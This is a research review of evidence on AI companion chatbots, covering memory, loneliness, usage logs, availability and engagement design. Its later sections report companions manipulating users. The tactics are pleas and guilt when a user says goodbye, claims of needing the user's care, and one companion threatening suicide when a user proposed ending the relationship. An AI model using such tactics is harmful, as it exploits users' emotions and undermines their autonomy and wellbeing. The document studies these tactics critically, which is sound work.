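Accurate memories can cause trouble too. Guo and colleagues interviewed 14 users of companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One had asked for something iced to cool down, and the companion repeated an old reminder to avoid cold drinks. Another said a companion still treated her as introverted in situations where she was outgoing. A third wanted the companion to ask before using what it remembered, while others cared more about being able to correct or delete its memories.

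Guo and colleagues used these interviews to write instructions that make a companion check five things before using a memory: whether it is still true, whether the user permits its use, whether it adds anything, why it is relevant now, and how much the companion can infer from it. The companion then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user before using it.

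The researchers tested the instructions on 80 invented situations with five language models. In one, a user wanted to celebrate after an exam had gone well, and a model without the instructions brought up the user's earlier worries about failing by suggesting they put them aside. Two AI judges preferred the replies written with the instructions, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. On two of the models, the full instructions had an advantage of only 6 and 8 points over a version that kept the general advice on conversation but left out the rules about memory. No users rated the replies, so the test shows that the approach is workable but not that people would prefer it.

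### Why the effects are so small

If users feel closer to a chatbot when it recalls something welcome and more distant when it recalls something unwelcome, the average effect of memory could be near zero even though memory matters to individuals. This might explain part of the results, but neither large trial reports how often its chatbot used a memory well or badly. Researchers could check by rating each recollection in the transcripts and seeing whether closeness rose after good ones and fell after bad ones.

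The short duration explains the five-day trial's result better than the four-week trial's. On the first day there was nothing to remember, so only four sessions could differ, and on the second day the summary still contained little. Kirk and colleagues tested memory for much longer and still found little effect. Even so, memory should become more valuable over years of use, as there is more history to draw on.

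The assigned topics probably mattered more. Akbulut and colleagues introduced a new topic every day and told the chatbot not to refer to earlier sessions in its opening message, so it couldn't start with a question like the one about the jasmine. They also told it not to reveal that it had a summary. Companion users seem to prefer a chatbot that uses its memory without mentioning it, but they also value returning to an unfinished subject, and a new topic each day gave them fewer chances to do that. In the four-week trial, people chose from 25 topics within their assigned area, which allowed more continuity, but they still couldn't choose freely.

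What the chatbots stored may also have mattered. *A Life of Its Own*, which compares the designs of companion and assistant systems, finds that companions more explicitly keep a history of the relationship. One companion, Miru, has instructions to track the user's emotional triggers and its growing familiarity with the user. A summary of facts about someone's love life is a different kind of record, although the summaries in the four-week trial came closer to a relationship history because they included the chatbot's claims about itself.

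Participants in both trials also had no prior relationship with the chatbot. Shared history means more in a relationship that someone already values, and the students who felt most familiar with their voice agent in one session tended to feel more remembered in the next. The trials therefore do not show whether memory strengthens an existing bond.

A companion's memory may matter mainly when it fails. Users of real companions often experience that loss, but nobody in the control groups did, because they had never got used to a chatbot that remembered them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) describes teenagers who kept biographies and copied old conversations to restore a companion's memory when it broke down. In the study by Sumida and colleagues, one student stopped trying to build a relationship with the agent after it forgot her cat's name, and treated the sessions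 as speaking practice from then on. But the students' sense of being remembered often recovered, returning to its earlier level after 16 of 24 sharp drops.

A trial could test how users are affected by expecting a chatbot to remember them. With participants' prior consent, researchers would give one group a chatbot with memory for a month, then switch the memory off for a random half. A second group would use the chatbot without memory throughout. If the people whose chatbot lost its memory became distressed or stopped confiding in it, while the second group felt no worse, expectation would be the likely reason.

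It is also possible that memory matters less to closeness than the theory suggests. A language model can respond attentively to whatever a user has just typed, which may provide most of the feeling of being understood. The students' enjoyment of a session was linked most strongly to the quality of the conversation, and not significantly to feeling remembered in that session. The control group in the five-day trial grew closer to a chatbot that remembered nothing from previous days. Turning memory off would therefore probably not stop new users from becoming fond of a companion, though it might reduce how much they reveal to it.

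## Surveys and studies that follow users for a year

Unlike most of the trials, surveys reach people who chose to use a companion and have used it for months or years. But these people weren't randomly assigned to use one, so it is again unclear what is cause and what is effect.

### How common daily use is

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 4% of the UK adults were already using AI for company or support every day, and 8% were using it weekly. The UK has about 55 million adults, so 4% would be around two million people.

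Other surveys give quite different figures, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries. The American non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed US teenagers in 2025. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots.

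| Group | What counted as use | Share who used it |
|---|---|---|
| UK adults | AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support | 33% in the past year; 4% daily |
| Adults in the UK, US, Canada and Australia | Chatbots for social purposes, including advice on life decisions | 26–30% in the past four months |
| US teenagers | AI companions | About three-quarters ever; more than half at least a few times a month |
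| Regular users of companion chatbots | Companion chatbots | 15% daily |

Both figures can include people who are not in daily contact with a companion. A teenager who tried one once out of curiosity counts towards the three-quarters, and an adult who asked ChatGPT whether to change jobs could count towards Folk and Dunn's figure.

Daily use is uncommon even among people who use AI for company. In the UK sample, about 12% of those who had used it this way in the past year did so daily (4 ÷ 33), close to the 15% among regular companion users. Findings about "users" therefore mostly describe people who talk to a chatbot less than daily.

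Asking people for their main reason for using a chatbot probably undercounts companionship. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, studied more than 1,000 users of Character.AI. According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), fewer than 12% named companionship as their main motive, but about half described their chatbots in relationship terms.

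### Surveys that point in opposite directions

*Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2026) is the survey that most directly links frequency of use to attachment. Its 612 respondents were people in China who used apps such as Talkie and Soul. More frequent users tended to be more attached. The standardised coefficient was 0.44, which means that people one standard deviation above average in frequency tended to be 0.44 standard deviations above average in attachment.

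More attached users were also less lonely (−0.32), had higher wellbeing (0.41) and had a clearer sense of self (0.51). Fabes and colleagues mistakenly report the last result as a less clear sense of self. Attached users also described a more active social life offline, the opposite of what one would expect if companions replaced friends.

Part of the link between frequency and attachment comes from the wording of the questionnaire. The frequency scale included an item about feeling that something was missing on a day without the companion, and the attachment scale included one about feeling upset without a daily chat. People who agree with one item will usually agree with the other, however often they talk to the companion.

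The survey may also have reached the wrong people. Liu and colleagues wanted users with at least six months' experience, but 39% of respondents said they had used their app for three months or less. A quarter said they had a doctorate, and 27% said they used the app for more than five hours a day. Some respondents may have answered carelessly, so these coefficients are weak evidence on their own.

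*The Rise of AI Companions*, by contrast, reports that companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing, especially among people who used the chatbots intensively and disclosed a lot to them. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) highlights lower wellbeing among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from a companion. But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most clearly among very lonely people.

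Differences in culture or between the apps might explain some of this disagreement. The users might also differ, with unhappy people confiding more in chatbots in one sample and sociable people being keen users in another. A survey taken once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Character.AI users a year later

Most of the same team then surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about 12 months later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). Half of the original group had already used the product for more than a year, so the study describes established users better than new ones.

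The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to disclose personal things. The intensity score included both time per day and feelings, such as whether people would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available. The score therefore reflects something close to separation distress as well as frequency of use.

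People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start also did so a year later (0.43). They went on to use them more for companionship (0.32) and to disclose more (0.28), even after the researchers controlled for initial levels of both. Each additional standard deviation of intensity nearly doubled the odds that someone was still using the product.

By contrast, people who confided more in the chatbots at the start did not go on to use them more intensively or more for companionship. This fits poorly with the idea, drawn from social penetration theory, that confiding in a chatbot deepens the relationship. In this group, the evidence that heavy use preceded confiding was clearer than the evidence for the reverse order.

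Zhang and colleagues also report that companionship use led to more intensive use later, which would complete a self-reinforcing loop. But that result depends on how they measured companionship. It appeared when people named companionship as their main purpose, but when the researchers instead classified people's own descriptions of the relationship, the coefficient was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

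Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Most of the increase was probably in mild forms of companionship, since the share of descriptions mentioning a romantic or intimate partner barely changed (3.3% to 3.6%).

People's views of a chatbot can change in much less than a year. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, companion users began to see the generic chatbot differently by the third week. In an earlier stage of that study, a survey of 303 companion users, the companion's psychological impact was most closely linked to how capable of thinking and acting it seemed, how much people felt they had a relationship with it, and how engaged they were. All of these people already had a companion, so the study cannot show how long a first bond takes to form.

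Of the 439 Character.AI users who returned to the study, 108 had stopped, and Zhang and colleagues recorded their engagement as zero. The paper describes these people in one place as having given up Character.AI and in another as no longer using chatbots at all. Any who had moved to a rival product may have kept much of the habit. However, the main results were similar when the researchers left these 108 people out.

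### How an indirect effect works

Zhang and colleagues proposed that heavy use lowers wellbeing by reducing the time people spend with others in person. To estimate an indirect effect of this kind, researchers multiply the coefficients along the path. For intensity of use, the calculation is:

- One standard deviation more intensity goes with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time.
- One standard deviation more in-person time goes with 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing.
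- −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024

A person whose use is one standard deviation more intensive should therefore have wellbeing about 0.024 standard deviations lower by this route. The published figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points on the seven-point wellbeing scale, so the difference is about 0.03 points, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own life. Wellbeing at the start of the year predicted wellbeing at the end far better, with a coefficient of 0.73.

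By the paper's own figures, lower in-person contact accounted for about 29% of the link between use and wellbeing, although the abstract says it "mainly explained" the link. The indirect link through in-person contact was −0.024, and a direct link of −0.06 remained after the researchers accounted for in-person time, for a total of about −0.084. The direct link was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that does not mean it was zero.

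The timing of the measurements is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time only in the follow-up survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. They also took the calculation's other two measures, use and wellbeing, from that survey. Intensity of use at the start of the year had no significant direct link with wellbeing at the end. The researchers also simulated people's use between the surveys, and the link with wellbeing weakened as the simulated figures moved closer to the first survey.

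Their models also did not include any effect of earlier wellbeing on later use. If people who were already unhappy turned to chatbots and went out less, the results could look much the same.

### What a 63% dropout does to the results

Of the original 1,182 people, 743 (63%) did not complete the second survey. The main reason was that about 700 people had left Prolific, the paid research website where Zhang and colleagues recruited them, and the researchers could no longer contact them. This is less worrying than if they had refused to answer more questions about chatbots, because leaving a survey website probably has less to do with chatbots.

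Heavy users and happier people were less likely to return for the second survey. Each additional standard deviation of intensity at the start lowered the odds of returning by about 37%. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but these figures overstate any decline because the first includes everyone and the second only those who returned, who were less happy to begin with.

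Dropout can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that over a year 500 heavy users become one point happier and another 500 become one point less happy, so the average does not change. If 29% of the happier group and 45% of the less happy group return, the second survey will include 145 users who became happier and 225 who became less happy. The overall return rate is 37%, as in the real study, but heavy users seem to have lost an average of (225 − 145) ÷ 370, or about 0.22 points. That is several times larger than the indirect effect through in-person time. The bias could just as easily hide real harm if the users who fared worst were the least likely to answer.

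Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a method named after the economist James Heckman. They estimated each person's chance of returning from information available at the start, then added a term based on that chance to their models. The correction works best with a factor that affects whether people return but has no other connection to the outcome. For this, the researchers used the number of tasks people had previously completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who came back. This is a reasonable choice, although people who do a lot of paid survey work may also spend more time alone. The correction also cannot account for anything the researchers did not measure, such as a breakup a month after the first survey.

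### Loneliness and chatbot use in both directions

Folk and Dunn surveyed people four times, four months apart, so they could test whether loneliness predicted later chatbot use and whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people took part at least once and 979 completed all four surveys.

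Researchers usually analyse data of this kind with a *cross-lagged* model, which uses each measure to predict the other at the next survey. In its simplest form it has two equations:

next loneliness = *a* × loneliness now + *b* × chatbot use now

next chatbot use = *c* × chatbot use now + *d* × loneliness now

The terms *a* and *c* account for the tendency of lonely people to stay lonely and of frequent users to remain frequent users. If *b* is above zero, people who use chatbots more become lonelier than their earlier loneliness would predict. If *d* is above zero, lonelier people later increase their use.

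Folk and Dunn found both patterns when they measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

Dunn attributes the difference to how quickly the two measures change. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she describes a sense of social connection as closer to a stable self-image, which a chatbot would be unlikely to reshape in a few months. That is plausible, but measurement error could produce the same result. A single question measures isolation imprecisely, so chatbot use may partly reflect existing isolation that the question missed. In the model, that earlier isolation would then look like an effect of the chatbot.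 A broader measure makes this mistake less likely.

A cross-lagged model also cannot rule out that other changes in people's lives explain the result. Suppose the closest friend of the woman with the jasmine moves abroad in March. By April the woman feels somewhat isolated and talks to her companion more. By August her friend rarely calls, and the woman feels much more isolated. The model would show chatbot use followed by greater isolation, even if the companion had made no difference or had helped a little. Folk and Dunn recorded major events in participants' own lives, such as breakups and moves, but would not have recorded a friend's departure.

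The same difficulty affects a comparison of Replika users' Reddit posts with those of other groups. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, who often said they had turned to AI when they were lonely or grieving, or after a breakup. Some of the distress in the posts may therefore have come from whatever led people to download the app.

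More sophisticated cross-lagged models separate each person's usual level of loneliness from temporary rises and falls. This accounts for constant differences between people, but not for events like the friend's move. The interval between surveys also matters, because surveys four months apart would miss a chatbot's effect on mood that lasts a week, or harm that appears after two years.

Folk told 404 Media (*Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*) that the effects were small and about equal in both directions, and he advised against calling them a "spiral". Average chatbot use also stayed about the same over the year, but it should have risen if loneliness and use had been quickly increasing each other across the whole group.

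### Whether chatbots take time from other people

Social displacement means time with an AI replaces time with other people. The best evidence for it comes from an experiment that randomly assigned daily contact. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The daily conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings, reduced life satisfaction and led people to eat dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, adds that participants spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

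The experiment included 12,365 people, half in each group. With that many participants, researchers can usually detect an average difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, so a clear effect may still be small. A small effect would also be compatible with the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, who found no significant effect of Replika on social health but had too few participants to detect one that small.

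The extra dinners eaten alone may not be due to time spent with the chatbot, since a short conversation each day leaves plenty of time for dinner with a friend. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or keep people dwelling on their problems, leaving them less inclined to go out. If so, a change in mood would come before the loss of contact, whereas Zhang and colleagues assumed the reverse. A daily time limit would do little to prevent this, since even one brief conversation could have the effect.

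The effect of a companion also depends on what the user would otherwise have done. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 300 new university students to message another student, message a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. According to 404 Media, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who messaged another student, and by about 2% in each of the other groups. Users therefore lose the most when an hour with a companion replaces an hour with a person. The woman with the jasmine probably isn't giving up a conversation with anyone when she writes at two in the morning, but she might otherwise have spent her hour on Sunday with a friend.

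Companions can also affect how people treat others offline. Of the ten long-term users whom Liu and colleagues interviewed before their survey, one said the companion had taught him to joke with coworkers, which made him bolder in conversation. Another retreated to the app during arguments because it never argued back. Both could truthfully report that they felt better for using it. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which users' mental health improved while their offline relationships got worse. A survey that measures only wellbeing could therefore miss harm to friendships.

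Some uses of a chatbot encourage contact with other people. In another experiment by Dunn and her colleagues, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the others talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the real conversation.

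## Usage records and the effect of constant availability

Unlike surveys, usage records don't depend on people remembering how they use a chatbot and being willing to admit it. Zhang and colleagues examined chat histories donated by Character.AI users and found that 47.8% of those who had not named companionship as their main use had had at least one companion-like conversation. But records show only what people typed and when, so researchers can learn little from them about what people felt or what else was happening in their lives.

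### Emotional conversations with general assistants

OpenAI had not studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it began working with MIT researchers in 2024, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Their joint paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analyses more than 3 million conversations. To protect privacy, the researchers used a language model to check each conversation for a set list of features, such as the user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. They concentrated on heavy users of the voice mode, defined as those who ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on a given day.

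Even among about 6,000 heavy users, a few people accounted for most of the emotional use. Most users showed any given sign of it in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed these signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

The researchers also fitted a trend over time for everyone who had used ChatGPT on at least 14 days. Signs of emotional involvement mostly stayed level or became less common, though they increased for a small group. This counts against the idea that frequent contact steadily makes most people more emotionally involved. But people entered the study only once they were already heavy users, so it would have missed any earlier rise. The records also cannot show whether the small group was responding to ChatGPT or to something else, such as a bereavement.

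Use was also uneven in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, part of the same project. Most participants stayed close to the required total of 140 minutes, while a few talked for much longer. In the top tenth by time spent talking, the largest group had the engaging voice and no set topic. An engaging design may lead people to talk for longer, but the top tenth included only about 98 people across nine conditions, so the result could also be chance.

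OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, and 0.15% of that would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI looked for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so its estimate is closer to a count of problematic use than of attachment bonds.

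OpenAI warns that such rare cases are hard to count. Suppose that one user in 1,000 has the problem, and that a classifier detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 people correctly and 999 wrongly. A classifier that missed most real cases could instead undercount them. OpenAI also reports that an update cut undesirable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%, but this figure measures ChatGPT's behaviour, not whether users became less reliant.

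Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. It classified 2.9% as emotional or personal, and companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. A later Anthropic analysis, described in the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, found that about 6% of a million conversations sought personal advice. The two analyses used different categories, so the figures do not show that such use doubled.

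Companionship can account for a small share of conversations but involve a larger share of users. If 1,000 people each have 20 conversations a week, and ten of those people have one conversation with Claude for company every night, companionship accounts for 70 of 20,000 conversations, or 0.35%. That is below Anthropic's figure, even though 1% of users talk to Claude for company every night. Anthropic did not analyse individual users, so its data cannot show whether this happens. It noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship.

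### Time spent in companion apps

People spend far longer in some companion apps than in general assistants. Financial News' *My Favorite Is AI* (2026) reports that in South Korea in August 2026, the average user of PolyBuzz, a character chat app, spent 13.5 hours in it, while the average ChatGPT user spent 2.3 hours. Users in their twenties spent an average of more than 61 hours that month in Zeta, a Korean character app, or about two hours a day.

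ChatGPT may still provide as much companionship in total as PolyBuzz because it has many more users. Its 17.1 million Korean users spent about 39 million hours in the app that month, compared with 1.36 million hours for PolyBuzz. If 3.5% of the time on ChatGPT went to companionship, that would equal all the time spent on PolyBuzz.

Character.AI's chief executive says its users average 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) gives an average of 3.5 minutes per session for companion platforms worldwide. The figures cover different products, but someone who opens an app about 23 times a day could match both. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes, may indicate dependence better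 than session length.

There are few published figures on return rates. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* reports that visitors to romantic and sexual companion sites come back less often than visitors to mixed-use ones. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes companion apps as having long sessions but losing many users over time. Average time per active user can therefore rise simply because casual users leave.

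### What people ask for at night

Most evidence on how use varies by time of day comes from assistants and wellbeing services. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Health was the most common topic on phones at every hour, and religion and philosophy moved up the ranking during the night. But the study ranked topics without reporting the number of conversations, so philosophy could rise at night just because people stop asking about work.

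Smaller services show different patterns. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) reports that use by 20 Swiss students peaked late at night and early in the morning. Users of ChatPal, a wellbeing chatbot described in *A Mental Health and Well-Being Chatbot*, were active at all hours but mostly during the working day.

*Use of Digital Peer Support for Employee Well-Being* reports that nearly two-thirds of sessions on a peer-support service fell outside business hours. If business hours are nine to five on weekdays, they cover 40 of the roughly 112 hours a week that people are awake, so people who used the service evenly throughout their waking hours would have 64% of their sessions outside business hours. The reported share therefore doesn't show a strong preference for evenings and weekends.

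### How availability could build a bond

Availability matters most when someone is upset. If the companion always answers at once and the reply brings some relief, the person begins to treat it as a safe haven, expecting that relief and perhaps turning to the companion sooner the next time.

A friend can offer better comfort but will be unavailable for many of these moments. If the woman with the jasmine is upset four nights a week and her friend is free on one of them, she could have 52 comforting conversations a year with the friend and 208 with the companion. She may also hesitate to call the friend a third time about the same manager, but she has no reason to hesitate with the companion.

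Users do describe companions this way. *INTIMA* (2025), which tests how AI models respond to bids for companionship, quotes the phrase "You're always here when I need to talk" from Reddit. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), participants tended to express dependence after telling a chatbot about their problems and receiving support. The theory predicts this order, but the study looked for harmful reliance, so it does not show how often people received the same support without becoming more dependent.

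*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companions also engage people's tendency to care for others. A companion could thus keep a user attached both by comforting her and by seeming to need her. Availability helps it comfort her, but its apparent need depends on what it says, and companies can remove that without making the app unavailable at night.

### Comfort without harm

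Reliable access could also be mostly good for people. If a dependable companion makes its user feel secure, attachment theory suggests that she may come to need it less. At two in the morning, she often has nobody else to talk to. Students in the Safespace study valued the chatbot for reflection between counselling sessions, and the ChatPal researchers considered it an advantage that people could use a chatbot when face-to-face services were closed.

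Anthropic found that people's messages became slightly more positive during supportive conversations. This is only modest evidence that the conversations comforted people, because people often begin by stating a problem and then discuss it in more neutral language. The finding also covers only single conversations, and a user could feel better after each one while becoming more reliant on the AI over a year.

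Dependence may also come from what is missing elsewhere in a person's life. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be no one else. Taking the companion away at night would not have given that person anyone to talk to. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* defines dependence by what the use displaces, such as sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. By that standard, nightly use is a problem if the person stays up for it, but not if they were already awake.

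Usage logs are compatible with both comfort and dependence. A user who is comforted by the app and one who depends on it may both open it at two in the morning, and the difference would show mainly when the app was unavailable.

### Features that bring people back

Users can start a conversation with a companion app whenever they want, and some apps also prompt conversations that users had not planned. Rauh and colleagues followed a script to test five popular companion apps, each before and after paying for a subscription. In all five, they found substantial "dark patterns", which are interface designs that benefit the maker at the user's expense.

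Linky has daily tasks, slot-machine games and unprompted messages from characters the user has never met, some of whom appear to be human. HiWaifu suggests similar characters when the user closes a chat. Replika's companion keeps a diary, which gives the impression that it has been active while the app was closed. Daily tasks encourage users to return by offering something new each day. A streak, which counts consecutive days of use, would be harsher because missing a day resets it.

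The audit shows what the apps contain, but not how much extra use each feature causes. *A Suite of Mobile Conversational Agents for Daily Stress Management (Popbots)*, an earlier study of stress-management chatbots, gives a rough idea. Participants had 291 conversations over a week, about 80% of them unprompted. Others probably followed a survey reminder at eight in the evening, and some people who checked in around then gave their source of stress as "Nothing". Evidently, a prompt can produce a conversation when the person has no need for comfort. According to the theory above, such conversations should do little to create a safe haven, though they may help form a habit.

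Companions can also prompt users for more contact. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* collected interviews and chat excerpts from 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with companions. Some companions claimed to need the user's care or coaxed users to keep talking, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers had approached some participants because they had posted about their experiences, so the study cannot show how common such behavior is.

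### Pleas when the user says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied what happens when users try to leave a conversation, first checking whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing companion. They were more common in longer conversations, with rates above half among some of the longest. A farewell therefore gives an app a recognisable cue that an engaged user is about to leave.

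The researchers then tested six companion apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with each chatbot before the researchers sent a prepared goodbye, although they call these "real farewells" in the abstract. Two of the researchers classified the replies and judged 59% manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

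The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Since the conversations were four exchanges long, these replies could not have depended on a long relationship. They may have come from instructions, training or the characters that users had created, but the audit cannot show which.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of manipulative replies to a goodbye by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and people could leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange ending in either a manipulative or a neutral reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

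| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Protesting that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Saying it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

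All five manipulative replies kept people longer. The paper describes the largest effect, a rise from 0.23 messages to 3.60, as up to 14 times more engagement. The same reply kept people chatting for 82 more seconds. If every manipulative reply on Replika worked that well, the average goodbye would take about 25 seconds longer (0.31 × 82), which would explain very little of the hours that heavy users spend in companion apps.

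Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five replies, often to correct or rebuke the chatbot, but it did not explain why they stayed longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed either, and guilt had no detectable effect, though people may feel little guilt towards a chatbot they met 15 minutes earlier. The researchers coded 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

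The hint deserves the most attention from regulators because it kept people longest without making them more likely to say they would quit. A company that watched only for complaints would drop the grabbing and keep the hint. But part of its effect may be ordinary courtesy, since people usually wait when they hear that a speaker has one more thing to say.

In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. That suggests it does not depend on rapport, but neither conversation was long enough for a bond to form. The experiments also did not test whether a plea brings people back the next day or makes them more attached. Someone who has relied on a companion for a year might find "I exist solely for you" much harder to dismiss than these participants did.

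### Outages, limits and reminders

Companies have introduced measures that might reduce heavy use, but have published little about whether they work. OpenAI says ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, but gives no results. The Decoder reports that Character.AI warns users about excessive use, but gives no results either.

Some laws now require break reminders. If these depend on session length, someone who opens an app 23 times a day for three and a half minutes each time would never see one. A reminder based on the day's total use would reach her, but she might dismiss it as easily as any other notification.

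Outages could provide better evidence, because they cut off access at times users did not choose. A company could compare people who usually talk to their companion at the hour of an outage with those who usually talk at other times, and see whether the first group used it more afterwards or stopped. The published evidence is mainly individual accounts. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* quotes one user who wrote, "I had a panic attack after waking up and finding the site unavailable," but notes that outages do not distress everyone.

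No published trial appears to have varied availability with enough participants to show its effect. The closest attempt was the Safespace study, in which Pinna and colleagues randomly assigned students to two or four weeks of access to a chatbot. Only 20 students produced enough data to analyse and six completed the final survey, so the researchers could not compare the groups. A larger trial with the same design would have tested the effect of longer access, but not the effect of being able to use the chatbot in the middle of the night.

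### A trial of availability

A better trial would give 800 people the same companion, with the same memory and a limit of 30 minutes a day, for eight weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use it at any hour, and the other half only between five and nine in the evening. The shared limit would keep the first group from talking for much longer than the second, but the researchers would still need to record how much time each person used. With 400 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

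The researchers could also randomly assign half of each group to receive a daily message from the companion, which would separate the effect of being able to reach it from that of being prompted to use it. Everyone would need access to a crisis line throughout. The researchers would have to ask participants whether they used other chatbots, since someone who can't open the companion at two in the morning might open ChatGPT instead.

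Existing questionnaires cover most of the outcomes. The researchers could reuse Kirk and colleagues' questions on separation distress and reliance, and Fang and colleagues' questions on whether people always needed the chatbot to be available and whether they became anxious or irritable without it. Asking the last question during the trial would bias the comparison, because the evening group would find the app closed every night and have more occasions for irritation. Both groups should therefore lose access for the same three days at the end and answer it then.

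A short daily survey could ask whether people had been upset, whom they had turned to and how they had slept. If constant availability builds dependence, people who had constant access should miss the companion more during those three days, especially if they were often upset at night. If it mainly provides comfort, they should have coped better with bad nights but should not miss the companion more. The survey would also show what the evening group did when the companion was closed. A night-time limit would be easier to defend if they slept or called a friend than if they lay awake with no one to talk to.

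## What users report when a bond forms and when it is broken

For *My Chatbot Companion* (2021), Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had made friends with the chatbot Replika. The relationships typically began with curiosity and superficial conversation. As users came to trust the chatbot, they told it more about themselves and became more emotionally involved. They found it accepting, understanding and non-judgmental, and felt the relationship was good for their wellbeing. Its effects on the rest of their social lives were mixed, and some felt a stigma about having such a relationship.

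Users sometimes talked to Replika less often once the relationship had settled but still valued it, as attachment theory predicts for a secure bond. Frequent contact may therefore matter most while a bond is forming.

Skjuve and colleagues then interviewed 25 Replika users over 12 weeks for *A Longitudinal Study of Human–Chatbot Relationships* (2022). The relationships mostly formed gradually, as social penetration theory predicts, but they varied widely. Some people grew close to Replika without discussing many subjects or confiding anything very intimate. This fits the year-long study of Character.AI users, in which confiding more at the start did not predict heavier use later. Technical problems and unexpected events held some relationships back or ended them. Interviews with contented long-term users would not have revealed this.

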